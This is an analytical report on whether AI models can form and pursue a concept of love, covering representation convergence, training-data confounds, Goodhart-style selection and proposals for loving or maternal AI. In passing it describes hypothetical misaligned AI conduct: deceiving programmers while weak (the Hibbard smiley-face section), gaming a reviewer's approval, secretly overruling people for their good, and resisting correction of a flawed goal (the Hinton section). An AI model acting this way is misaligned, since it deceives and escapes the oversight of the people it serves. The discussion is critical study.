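In *Too Categorical to be Human*, the models' emotion concepts were tidy and also similar from one model to the next. For the same emotion, the average distance between two models' clouds was 2.37. The researchers also divided the human participants at random into eight small groups, and the average distance between two groups' clouds was 4.14.

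As with the other results, much of this gap comes from noise. When the researchers added noise to the models' ratings, the distance between models rose to 3.76, closing almost four-fifths of the gap. The models still agreed with one another more than the human groups did on each of the 15 emotions.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, named after Plato's view that the things we observe are imperfect copies of ideal forms. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains, the hypothesis treats images, texts and sounds as partial observations of a single underlying reality. It predicts that as models grow and improve, their representations should converge on the structure of that reality, even if one model learned from pictures and another from text. Applied to emotions, the hypothesis could be taken to mean that models have discovered natural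 boundaries that individual people perceive only imprecisely.

The evidence was that more capable models had more similar representations. One way to measure similarity is to take an item, list its ten nearest neighbours in each of two models, and count how many appear on both lists. For example, a sentence about a widow's second cup might lie near one about a man who keeps his late wife's coat. If it does in both models, they group things in at least partly the same way.

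Later research has weakened the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise similarity scores. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a sentence was compared with another model's representation of an unrelated one, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled scores. With 1,000 items, for instance, two lists of ten neighbours would share only about 1% of their items by chance.

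After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Models still matched on which items are neighbours, even when trained on different kinds of data, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models holds only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the overall and neighbour-based measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it's not obvious how to interpret the contrast between their results.

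Two models with shared neighbours would agree that the cup and the coat belong together, but they could still disagree about where love ends. One might count loyalty to an employer as barely love and the other as just short of it, even if their lists of neighbours were nearly identical.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection, that correlations between representations can't solve the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern becomes active for love and also for any letter that ends with a row of kisses. It might represent love and sometimes activate by mistake, or it might correctly represent "love or a row of kisses". Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't help us decide which. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task.

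### The shared-data confound

Models may agree about guilt because they were trained on the same novels and advice columns, not because guilt has a natural boundary. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that models from the same company did not agree with each other significantly more than models from different companies did, and suggested that shared pre-training data could explain the agreement better than shared training methods.

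Agreement between separately trained models is weaker evidence that a concept is natural if the models learned about it from the same books. Suppose, as an invented example, that we think a concept is equally likely to be natural or not, and that models will converge on it 90 per cent of the time if it is natural. If they would also converge on an unnatural concept 80 per cent of the time because they read the same books, their agreement raises the probability that the concept is natural from 50 per cent to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent. If they had learned from unrelated sources, and would have converged on an unnatural concept only 10 per cent of the time, their agreement would raise it to 90 per cent.

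Models agree with one another more than people do, which makes shared writing a more plausible explanation but doesn't prove it. People live among emotions, so if there are real boundaries between emotions, people should tend to agree on them too. But each person sees only a few lives, whereas a model reads about millions. Abe and colleagues found that models' beauty ratings were closer to an individual's ratings than another individual's were, as we would expect if each model had learned something like the average taste. Two good estimates of the same average will agree, whether it is an average of measurements of a real thing or of local habits.

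Comparing language models with image models only slightly reduces the problem of human influence on the training data, because people chose the photographs too. Comparing models with human brains, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* does, doesn't remove it either, since people wrote the text the models learned from. AlphaZero avoids the problem because it learned without human games, but chess involves nothing like friendship.

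Researchers could partly test where models' emotion concepts come from by training models on separate languages. A model trained only on Hungarian might separate *szerelem* (romantic love) from *szeretet* (non-romantic love) more sharply than one trained only on English. That would show that models' concepts depend on their training texts. It could not show whether a learner would form either concept without human texts, because humans wrote both sets of texts, and Hungarian and English speakers have read translations of one another's books.

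### An experiment with two worlds

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the world and the descriptions of it independently. Loyalty is a good concept to start with because it is part of love and easier to define than love itself.

Suppose researchers simulate a world whose inhabitants farm in pairs and sometimes fall ill. In one version, some inhabitants always stay with a sick partner and others always leave. In the other, everyone tosses a coin to decide whether to stay, so nobody's past behaviour predicts what they will do next. The researchers produce two chronicles of each version. The first records only events, including many irrelevant ones, such as who wore a hat. The second also consistently calls the same inhabitants "loyal". In the coin-toss version, the researchers choose these inhabitants arbitrarily.

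The researchers then train networks of several designs to predict what comes next in each chronicle, using no human text. Would the networks come to represent some inhabitants as loyal?

| | Events only | Events and the word "loyal" |
|---|---|---|
| Staying is a lasting trait | Yes, if the concept is natural | Yes, on either explanation |
| Staying is a coin toss | No, on either explanation | Yes, if networks copy the chronicler |

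Today's language models are like the networks at the top right, for which both explanations predict the same result. The informative cases are at the top left and bottom right. If networks that had read only about events still grouped together the inhabitants who stay, and networks of different designs grouped them in the same way, loyalty would have passed a fair test of naturalness. If networks in the world of coin tosses also learned the chronicler's arbitrary label, that would show agreement can come from shared text alone. Both could easily happen, and then we would learn very little from the agreement of models trained on human writing.

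The researchers could detect the concept by training a classifier on the networks' activations, with an untrained network as a control. They could then use steering to check that the networks' predictions depend on the distinction.

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that programming some inhabitants always to stay builds loyalty into the world, so it's hardly surprising if a network finds it. A better version would let the inhabitants learn how to prosper without programming in any such trait, then check whether any of them had become reliably loyal before training networks on their history.

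A network would need further examples to learn caring love, because a man who stays with his wife out of concern for her usually does the same things as a man who stays because he made a vow. But if the husband caught a disease that would kill his wife if she caught it too, the man who cared about her would move out to the barn, while the man with the vow would stay. Training would push a network to distinguish the two men only if cases like this came up often enough to affect its predictions.

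## Why a good concept of love may still fail as a goal

Suppose the training works, and a network learns to tell the husband who would move out to the barn from the one who would stay because of his vow. The network then has something close to the concept of caring love, but it uses that concept only to predict the next line of the chronicle.

Anyone who wants an AI to act lovingly therefore also has to make the AI's goal refer to one particular concept among those it has, a task called pointing. Yudkowsky thought this difficulty explained more of his disagreement with Wentworth.

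### Knowing what is loving and caring about it

Training corrects an AI's beliefs more reliably than its goals. If the network predicts that the man with the vow will move to the barn, the next line shows the error, and training adjusts the network. But if it predicts both men's behavior perfectly without caring about either wife, training has no prediction error to correct.

Developers can influence a model's goals somewhat by rewarding kind replies. But a model whose goal is a widow's wellbeing and a model whose goal is a good rating will write her much the same letter while a reviewer is reading. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for Yudkowsky's book with Soares, repeats his complaint that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue a chosen concept, however good the concept is. Its example is ChatGPT, which says that nobody should egg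 on a psychotic person but then does so itself.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett asks whether GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic, since it seems to follow directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. He argues that they overestimated how hard it would be to specify what people value. He doesn't claim that they expected AIs to misunderstand human values.

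This seems to be progress, because developers can now ask one model whether an act is loving and use its verdicts to train another system or to choose among that system's plans. Imperfect verdicts can still be useful, but mistakes matter much more when a capable system is searching for acts that the model will judge loving.

### How selection finds the mistakes

Suppose an AI can treat people in 10,000 ways, of which 100 are loving, and has a test for lovingness that is right 99 per cent of the time. The test passes 99 of the 100 loving ways. It also passes 1 per cent of the 9,900 unloving ways, which is another 99. If the AI picked at random from the 198 ways that passed, it would act lovingly half the time.

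Now suppose the AI chooses whichever way passes with the least effort. If even one of the 99 unloving ways that passed takes less effort than all the loving ones, the AI will always choose an unloving way, as long as the test and the effort each way takes stay the same. An unloving way is quite likely to take the least effort, because loving treatment usually requires time and attention. Sending the widow an affectionate automatic message each morning takes almost no effort, and it might pass.

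If 5 per cent of the unloving ways are cheaper than any loving one, and the test's mistakes fall on cheap and costly ways alike, the chance that the AI goes wrong is 1 − 0.95⁹⁹, or about 99 per cent. A better test helps, but a wider search can cancel the improvement:

| Ways considered | Test is right | Unloving ways that pass | A random choice is loving | The cheapest is unloving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
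| 10,000 | 99% | 99 | 50% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 1 | 99% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99 | 99% | 99% |

In the last row, researchers who checked a random sample of what the test passed would find that 99 per cent of it was loving, and they might reasonably conclude that the AI was safe. A second test whose mistakes were independent of the first's would remove nearly all the remaining unloving ways. But two tests trained on the same books would probably share many mistakes, such as approving whatever sounds tender.

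The worry is older than language models. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed machines whose "primary, innate emotion is unconditional love for all humans". Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then build this learned ability into more powerful machines and use human happiness as their reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would certainly not be fooled by them.

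In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that the machine wouldn't have to be fooled. Suppose its training examples are three smiling faces marked "yes" and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car marked "no". These examples fit both a concept of smiling that includes molecular smiley faces and one that excludes them. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures 256 pixels square, and two to the power of that number of ways to divide them into smiles and everything else, so no realistic set of examples can single out one concept. People reject the molecular smiley face because they know what Hibbard's machine is for. If they were sorting paintings, they might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint.

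The number of concepts that fit a neural network's examples has turned out to be a poor guide to how it generalises, because generalisation isn't a random selection from those concepts. A present-day language model can easily explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person.

But Yudkowsky's last step does not depend on a bad concept. Suppose the machine agrees with Hibbard about which expressions are smiles. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies. A reader added that a machine able to foresee this would behave well at first mainly to deceive its programmers, because the smiles it earned from them would be trivial compared with those it could make later.

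Love is a better target than smiling, but it could fail in the same way. An AI that understood caring love perfectly and aimed to maximize loving acts would have a reason to keep people ill, because sick people receive more devoted nursing. A loving nurse wants her patients to get well. Her goal is their good, and the concept of love describes her attitude towards them. Builders who make love an AI's goal may therefore get an AI that tries to produce more of this attitude in the world without having it.

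### When nobody is there to approve

Training also leaves it unclear what an AI's goal refers to when nobody is checking. In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth argued as devil's advocate that the imaginary machine that models the world as quantum fields could also pass exams by predicting what the grader would mark as correct, without reasoning about what the questions meant.

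A reader asked why it would matter if a machine lacked our concepts, as long as it did everything as well as one that shared them. The reader suggested that people could tell it to optimise a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth replied that the machine would do well at the goal as represented in its own concepts, and that its notion of the company or of accepting might be very different from ours.

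Another commenter argued that the obvious remedy, having the machine predict what people would say if asked, works only while there are people whose answers can correct it. For example, trainers might reward the machine for matching a philosopher's moral verdicts. During training, his opinion, the sound waves in his study and the computer memory that stores his words all carry the same information, so the machine could learn to track any of them. If its goal refers to the sound waves, it will keep tracking them after he leaves the study, although they no longer have anything to do with morality. It could still simulate what he would have said, but its goal would give it no reason to.

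The commenters raised several objections:

- Reading people's opinions out of the quantum fields would be a core skill for such a machine, and training on human writing would have tested it thoroughly.
- If the machine goes wrong only in new situations, this is an ordinary failure to generalise, and progress on generalisation should help. The example's defender replied that the machine would generalise perfectly well but in a direction nobody wanted, and that researchers can't test what it does in their absence by being present.
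- Somebody could always be present. The defender doubted that anyone would check every output of a widely used chatbot.

The defender called the example a worst case. Real systems are likely to be less alien, because a system with limited computing power needs summaries, and "person" and "opinion" are very good ones. One critic also asked whether the machine couldn't represent human values, or whether it had many poor representations of them and nobody could find the good one. The second problem seems to be the real one, and it doesn't depend on the quantum fields. A system with ordinary human concepts could still learn to aim at what a reviewer would call loving if she saw it, which differs from what is loving in all the cases she never sees. Having human concepts at least puts the intended goal among the simpler ones that the system could learn.

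### Whether love is a single thing to point at

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Ah Motiva 2* that a human value consists of the other contents of a mind, rather than being a separate item that a goal could refer to, as this report has so far treated love. For example, someone with an old friend notices her in the street sooner than he would notice an acquaintance, and seeing her can revive a friendship that has been fading. He does some things better with her, and doing them makes him want her there. If he lost all his memories, habits and expectations concerning her, it is hard to see what would be left of the friendship, except perhaps a moment of warmth on meeting her.

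Benson-Tilsen considers whether this is a quirk of how humans came about, and whether a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate from its abilities. He answers "Maybe!" and claims only that human values are currently spread out in this way. He also allows that a trusted note that "so-and-so is a good friend" could sometimes be enough alone.

His view would help explain why adding the "loving" vector to Claude could make its advice warmer but worse. If love is spread through a mind, a single direction in a model's activations may capture only one sign of love.

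But an AI may not need to hold a value as a human does to serve it. A dying man can leave money for his sister's care, and his executor can carry out the wish without loving her. The executor won't know some things that the brother knew, such as never to send her lilies, but he can learn many of them by asking her.

Benson-Tilsen also describes a value that is easier to separate from the rest of a mind, the wish for a parliament to make decisions. This value specifies how people should settle questions that nobody has thought of yet, rather than which laws should pass. Caring love may be partly like this, since it includes a willingness to find out what is good for someone in circumstances that neither person foresaw. Benson-Tilsen warns that such a value lasts only if the process can keep up with new developments. A parliament that fails to understand a powerful new technology will lose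 control to those who do.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) starts from the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, which an agent gets now, and value, the reward it can expect from its situation. He suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which we have been rewarded, and that the brain attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts. A child who has been fed and comforted at her grandmother's house may come to value being there for its own sake. These feelings vary with context, so a woman walking home alone at night may dislike a route she finds pleasant by day.

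An AI that used this definition would first work out what a person finds rewarding, then which feelings she attaches to which concepts, and finally how she would rank different outcomes. It would judge its own actions by the same standard, so it would not rewrite her brain to make her easier to please if she would not approve.

Sotala suggests that when the AI is unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it. This works badly for caring love. A dying woman who arranges for her husband to have friends around him will get no reward from a future in which she is dead, and a false report that he was happy would comfort her as much as a true one.

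Sotala also acknowledges that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against desires they endorse. He adds that people may reach different values depending on the order in which they think about moral dilemmas, so there may be no single set of values for an AI to learn.

### Misreading what people value

A system that learns people's values from their behaviour can also go wrong by misunderstanding how they see their situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who stands in a bike lane without realising it. An observer who assumes she knows about the lane may conclude she wants a bicycle to hit her.

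The researchers studied this mistake in inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from what people do to what they find rewarding. The standard version assumes that people know how the world responds to their actions. Let *T* be how it really responds and *T̃* how a person thinks it responds. If one observer takes her misunderstanding into account and another doesn't, the gap between their performances on the real task is at most

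γ · *R* / (1 − γ)² · max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁

Here *R* is the size of the largest reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last term is the largest mismatch between *T* and *T̃* for any single action. The formula multiplies this mismatch by 90*R* when γ is 0.9 and by 9,900*R* when γ is 0.99, so small misunderstandings can matter a great deal to an observer who plans far ahead.

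But the formula only gives an upper limit on the gap, and that limit is of little use for big misunderstandings. If γ is 0.9 and *R* is 1, the limit for a completely misunderstood action is 180, even though no two plans can differ by more than 20 in total.

Rane and colleagues then tested whether the mistake occurs in practice. Their example is Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by walking through an unlocked building, so if she thinks it is locked, she will go to the restaurant. The researchers represented this situation with mazes of solid blocks, some of which contained passable squares called notches. They simulated walkers who did or didn't understand notches and who preferred either a pink goal or a yellow one, and sent each through three mazes.

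In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but doesn't understand notches. She reaches pink in one maze and settles for yellow in the other two. The standard method inferred with high confidence that she preferred yellow. A version that also allowed for her misunderstanding the notches inferred that she preferred pink.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a walker who thinks she can reach both goals goes to her favourite 95 per cent of the time, and that we start with no opinion about her preference or her understanding. She visits pink once and yellow twice. If we assume that she understands notches, she is 19 times as likely to prefer yellow as pink. If we allow that she may not understand them, she may have gone to yellow only because she couldn't see a way to pink. The probability that she prefers pink is then 91 per cent.

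The researchers also showed 100 people replays of the walks and asked which goal each walker preferred. At least 98 per cent answered correctly in each of the three easier cases, and 70 per cent did in the hardest. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the fuller method's and at 0.76 with the standard method's.

These correlations rest on only four cases. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can reason about someone else's concepts when prompted, but not how often they do it unprompted. The program had a similar advantage, since the researchers built in the one misunderstanding that mattered. They acknowledge that real situations have countless more features and that such a simple model would not be enough.

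The same mistake could make an AI misread love. Suppose a man hasn't visited his brother for ten years because he wrongly believes that his brother wants nothing to do with him. An AI that assumed he knew the truth would conclude that he didn't care. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can try to align their values. But aligned concepts would not be enough, because an AI that understood both brothers perfectly could use its understanding to keep them apart.

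### Why people can trust one another anyway

These arguments may seem to imply that we shouldn't trust other people either, since people's concepts also differ and are imprecise. Yet parents leave their children with babysitters. One reply is that human brains are much alike. The selection example suggests another reply, which would hold even if they weren't.

A friend deciding how to treat the widow may think of five options, four of them unloving. If she judges each with the same 99 per cent accuracy as the AI's test, the chance that she mistakes at least one of the four for loving is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 per cent. The AI used that test to search 10,000 options and let through 99 unloving ones. The widow will also tell the friend if she gets it wrong, and the friend can do only limited harm in an afternoon.

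The commenter who raised this objection under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* allowed for a big enough difference in power between the two people. We are much less trusting when there is such a difference. For example, courts supervise people who manage an elderly relative's money, even though most of these people know what kindness is.

So an AI doesn't need a perfect concept of love to be trustworthy. How imprecise the concept can safely be depends largely on how widely the AI searches and how soon somebody can stop it. An assistant that suggests a few familiar options and waits for an answer is much more like the friend than like the AI in the selection example.

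### Redirecting an AI's search

Wentworth doesn't rely on ordinary training to make a concept an AI's goal, so one of his hopes is that researchers could do it directly. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a way to do this. It assumes that an AI has natural concepts which researchers can find, and that it chooses what to do using a general search process that could serve many different goals. Researchers would find the concept they wanted and the search process, then rewire the process to pursue that concept.

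To show that people have such a search process, Wentworth lists tasks one man did in his job over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, resolving neighbours' complaints about a party and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Wentworth thinks someone with the right tools could direct a person's search at a single goal, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal human, since most people seldom use the process so deliberately.

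He thinks researchers probably wouldn't find human values ready-made in the AI, and would have to write the target in terms of the AI's own concepts. He guesses that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values". Researchers would also have to repeat the procedure as training continued, so that the AI didn't become dangerous before they redirected it. He would not want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target would be fatal.

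One commenter doubted that capable AIs will work this way. No system can compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so an AI might think of ten and choose the best. Most of its intelligence would then go into coming up with the ten. Suppose developers had trained an AI to keep people talking, and researchers then redirected its search towards what is good for the widow. It might still think of ten ways to prolong the conversation and pick the kindest. If each plan had a 1 per cent chance of being loving, none of the ten would be loving about 90 per cent of the time.

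Another commenter compared such an AI to a chess program whose shortcuts all help it win. Those shortcuts would be of little use if someone told the program to end up with as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. Straight-line distance helps find a way through a maze, whatever the destination. Similarly, knowing how the widow's bank handles large transfers would help an AI protect her savings or steal them. The commenter who had doubted the proposal came to think that an AI could plausibly be built this way, but still expected real systems to be more specialised.

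Even if the rewiring worked perfectly, researchers would have to choose the right concept. The "loving" vector in Claude was fairly easy to find and has the right name, but a powerful AI whose search was directed at it might only find ingenious ways to be tender. It might tell the widow that the man she met online sounds wonderful, even if she needed a warning about him.

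## Proposals to make love or care an AI's aim

Anyone who proposes love as an AI's aim has to specify which kind of love they mean, since an AI that aims at tenderness does little for a widow who needs a warning. They should also say who decides what counts as loving, and what the AI should do when love conflicts with someone's wishes or with another person's good. Most existing proposals are clearer about the kind of love than about these other two questions.

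### Equal love for everybody

Prinzing proposes giving an AI of roughly human ability the final goal of loving humanity. He hopes to avoid what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a perverse instantiation, where a machine follows an instruction literally but defeats its purpose. For example, a machine with the goal of maximising happiness might implant electrodes in our brains and keep us in a stupor. A machine that loved us would care how our lives went, and Prinzing expects it to understand love better as it became more intelligent.

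By love he means the companionate and compassionate kinds, not passion or attachment. He explicitly sets aside how an AI would learn such a concept and how anyone would express it in code, assuming that both problems have been solved. Language models make it easier to accept that an AI could learn the concept than it was in 2017, when he presented the idea. But he also hopes that the AI's understanding of love will deepen, which requires the AI to start with a good concept and treat it as a fallible guess about what love really is. If its goal refers to the concept it started with, it may later learn that people meant something else and see this only as a fact about people, not as a reason to change its goal.

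Prinzing wants an AI to love all persons, and suggests that it could find out largely for itself who counts as a person. He recognizes that an AI that loved foetuses and animals might prevent abortions and meat-eating. Letting the AI decide who counts as a person doesn't remove the danger that it will impose its answer.

Prinzing prefers love to two other proposed aims, coherent extrapolated volition and moral modelling. Under coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, an AI does what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Prinzing objects that the computation would be enormous, that idealised people might still agree on very little, and that nobody can show a machine an example of an idealised person. Under Bostrom's moral modelling, an AI works out what is morally right and does it. Prinzing objects that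 a machine would have to learn moral concepts from human beings, who dispute them at every level, whereas people largely agree about what love is and can point to examples.

This overstates the advantage of love. People may agree that trust and concern are central to it and still disagree, like the dying man's daughters, about what it requires. There are also no examples of a human who loved eight billion people while being far more powerful than all of them. Parents of small children come closest, but few adults want to be treated like small children.

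### Overruling people for their own good

In one of Prinzing's examples, Bea wants a house by the sea. Abe loves her, but if he believes the house would be bad for her, his love need not lead him to buy it. A superintelligent Abe could also stop her from buying it herself. Prinzing responds that a superintelligence would know more about well-being than, for example, a zealot who converts people by force to save their souls. Prinzing also argues that a loving AI would be strongly averse to imposing its own idea of a good life on anyone, because autonomy is an important part of well-being.

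But if autonomy is only a part of someone's good, a big enough gain in another part can outweigh it. Suppose an AI calculates that overruling a smoker would lower his well-being by 3 units but that the extra years of health would raise it by 5. It should take away his cigarettes, and do so secretly if he would mind that less. To protect his choice, builders would have to make his autonomy a limit on what the AI may do for his good. Prinzing thinks love has limits of this kind, since someone who killed a healthy man to give his organs to five patients could not plausibly claim to have loved him. But he doesn't say whether overruling a competent adult breaks such a limit.

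Because he doesn't regard loving as a way of maximising anything, his AI would at least not keep people ill in order to nurse them. But he admits that nobody can specify the procedure people follow when they act lovingly.

### Two patients and one liver

One worry about an AI that loves everyone is that people who love a murderer sometimes help him. Prinzing answers that they can do this because they love his victims less. An AI that loved everyone equally would not harm one person to satisfy another's malice. Where people merely want incompatible ways of life, the AI could give them separate places to live, such as an agrarian society for a hermit and a free market for a hedge fund manager. If two people each refused to have anything to do with the AI unless it hated the other, Prinzing suspects it would withdraw from both.

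These proposals deal well with malice and with wants that can be satisfied separately, but they don't help when two decent patients need the same liver. An AI that loved both patients equally would have a reason to save each of them but no reason to prefer either. It would need a further principle, such as holding a lottery or choosing the patient more likely to survive. Hospitals already argue about these principles without mentioning love.

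Some philosophers see love as partial by nature, which makes equal love for everyone seem contradictory. Prinzing asks what impartiality is, "if not equal partiality towards all". Parents can love three children equally without seeing them as interchangeable. But a mother also puts her three ahead of other people's children, and nobody can put everyone ahead of everyone else. Without that priority, equal love is closer to the aid worker's benevolence. That may be preferable to love in a very powerful AI, and Prinzing allows that his proposal may in practice amount to something like weighing everyone's interests equally, within certain limits.

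### A skill that requires no feelings

*Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) makes a more modest proposal, treating love as a skill that a machine could practise without feeling affection or pretending to. It describes love as unconditional support that enables people to pursue their own growth. Following the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, Lehman divides the skill into care for a person's growth, responsibility (being able and ready to respond), respect for the direction in which the person wants to grow, and a deepening knowledge of them. He mainly wants to improve systems such as social media feeds, which often learn to offer whatever keeps people watching.

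To show what goes wrong, Lehman simulated a person wandering around a grid, looking for squares that satisfy five levels of need, from food and shelter up to creative work. Lower needs come first, and every need returns with time. In a supportive grid, the more attractive a square is, the faster it satisfies. In another grid, he added squares for belonging that attract strongly but satisfy slowly, as social media may. The simulated person spent longer trying to meet needs and met fewer of them. When an optimiser redesigned the supportive grid to hold the person's attention, it filled the grid with squares that attract strongly but satisfy slowly. Lehman built the difference between attraction and satisfaction into the simulation, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

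He then tested whether davinci-003, an OpenAI language model of the time, could do better than counting minutes. He gave it a log in which someone spends about 65 per cent of the time on social media and the rest working and eating. When he asked it to judge, as a thoughtful friend would, whether the person was flourishing, it consistently answered no. But some people do flourish online, so Lehman created two kinds of simulated user who behave the same way. One kind feels worse after browsing, and the other has found a supportive community. The model misjudged the second kind when it had only their behaviour to go on, but it reliably told the two apart when it could ask the users how they felt.

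This is the most useful finding in the paper for anyone specifying an aim, because it lets the person concerned draw the boundary. A general idea of what is good for people serves as a first guess, which her own account can override. The test was easy, though, because a language model both played the users and judged them, and the unhappy users readily admitted to feeling inadequate. Lehman stresses that people often misunderstand what would fulfil them. If a real user insists that watching ten hours of videos a day is making her life better, we have reason to believe her out of respect but to doubt her out of care. Lehman would let her opt out or, ideally, choose a different version of the system. That seems right for a recommender, even though the people who most need help may switch it off.

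Another experiment gave simulated users partners. The users kept diaries about their relationships, from which the model inferred whether each partner was anxious, avoidant or secure in love. It made no mistakes about anxious–avoidant and secure–secure couples when it had at least four entries and was 95 per cent confident, but it usually mistook an insecure person with a secure partner for secure. In the grid, anxious users who heard what the model had inferred moved on to secure partners sooner. The partners in the grid are only squares, so effects on them don't count. A real avoidant partner might have grown if an anxious user had stayed, and a machine that loved them both would have to weigh that.

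### An AI mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2025 that a superintelligent AI should have something like maternal instincts. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his speech at a conference in Las Vegas that August. He expected any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain control, and the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". According to TechCentral.ie, he wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that "we are the babies" and acknowledged that technology company heads would probably resist the idea because they assume that humans must stay in control.

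Hinton proposes this aim but, Entrepreneur reports, said he didn't know how to achieve it technically. When an interviewer asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really", as Balogh (2026) recounts in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. He repeated the aim in October 2026, telling The Telegraph that "we should make them so they really care about us". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* notes that researchers still have no reliable way to do this.

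The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI* reports that Hinton wants a maternal AI to protect us from AI systems that don't care about us. A mother's love combines caring love with attachment, which Prinzing excludes. Mothers have this love for their own children, and they can be a danger to other people's. If one AI mothered everybody, it would have to choose between two patients who need the same liver, as Prinzing's AI would. If each AI mothered its own users, it might favour them unfairly, like parents who bribe a school to admit their son.

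The comparison also gives little reassurance that an AI would do what people want. A baby controls its mother only by crying and getting a response. She decides what the crying means, and she won't give the baby scissors just because it wants them. According to a report that KVIA carried, Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that the metaphor was "the wrong way to frame it" and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. The writer at TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist because it assumes that care is feminine and self-sacrificing. Hinton could avoid the assumption that care is feminine by saying "parent", but he can't easily drop the self-sacrifice, since he wants the AI to care about us more than it cares about itself.

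Good parents also try to make themselves unnecessary. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) draws on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that a good carer supports the other person's growing ability to act for herself, and on Brian Christian, who adds that carers often go against someone's immediate wishes for the sake of her flourishing. Rousse contrasts caring with catering, which means giving people what they ask for. He fears that AI systems that cater to us will erode our capacity to care about things. On his view, if a grateful son asks for a letter to his father, an AI should help him work out what he wants to say rather than just write it for him. A son who only wants the letter may reasonably resent this, and the help is still paternalistic even though it aims at his autonomy. Unlike children, people also could not grow up and leave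 home if the AI remained far more capable than they were.

Hinton also argues that the instinct would last. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he said that even if a superintelligence could rewrite its own code, its designers should ensure that it wouldn't want to remove the instinct (Magdaleno 2026, *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*). A mother may long to sleep while her baby cries, but she would not give up her instinct, because she knows that losing it would harm the baby. However, an AI that cared about a slightly wrong version of what is good for us would be just as reluctant to change, and it would have a reason to stop us from correcting it.

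### Care among the thirsty

In a November 2026 preprint, Balogh tries to build a small version of what Hinton has in mind. In a simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, which they need within two steps. A network can bring water, replace poisoned water, or carry on with a rewarding task of its own. Balogh first proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people, changing which outcomes count as harm does not change what it learns. Care therefore has to come from outside the learner's own reward.

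Balogh supplies it as a fixed list of grades: 1 for helping or doing no harm, 0.2 for leaving a request unmet, and 0 for giving anyone poisoned water. A second network, the "mother", teaches the first to score each action *a* in a situation *s* by

*g*(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *C*(*s*, *a*)

where *C* is the smallest level of harm that the network can be sure of not exceeding if it takes the action and chooses well afterwards. It may take only actions that score at least ½, or the highest-scoring ones if none do. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. Carrying on with its own task harms nobody yet, but scores 0.2, because the network will then have no time both to replace the water and to deliver it. Only replacing the water at once passes.

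In the main experiment, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials. The restriction holds however large the network's own reward becomes, whereas a large enough reward could override a rule that only multiplied an action's value by its score. But Balogh has no general result showing that a network would choose to keep the restriction, which is what Hinton's comparison with mothers was supposed to explain.

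This is a very thin sense of care, and Balogh decided what counts as care by writing the list. The rule also has a gap when people's needs conflict. When an action affects several people, it gets the lowest of their scores. If two people each need water immediately and the network can reach only one, helping one scores 0.2 because the other goes without, and helping neither also scores 0.2. The rule permits both options, so the network chooses between them based on its own reward. If the reward for its task is high enough, it will leave both people thirsty, whereas anyone who loved them would bring water to one.

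### Words in their ordinary meaning

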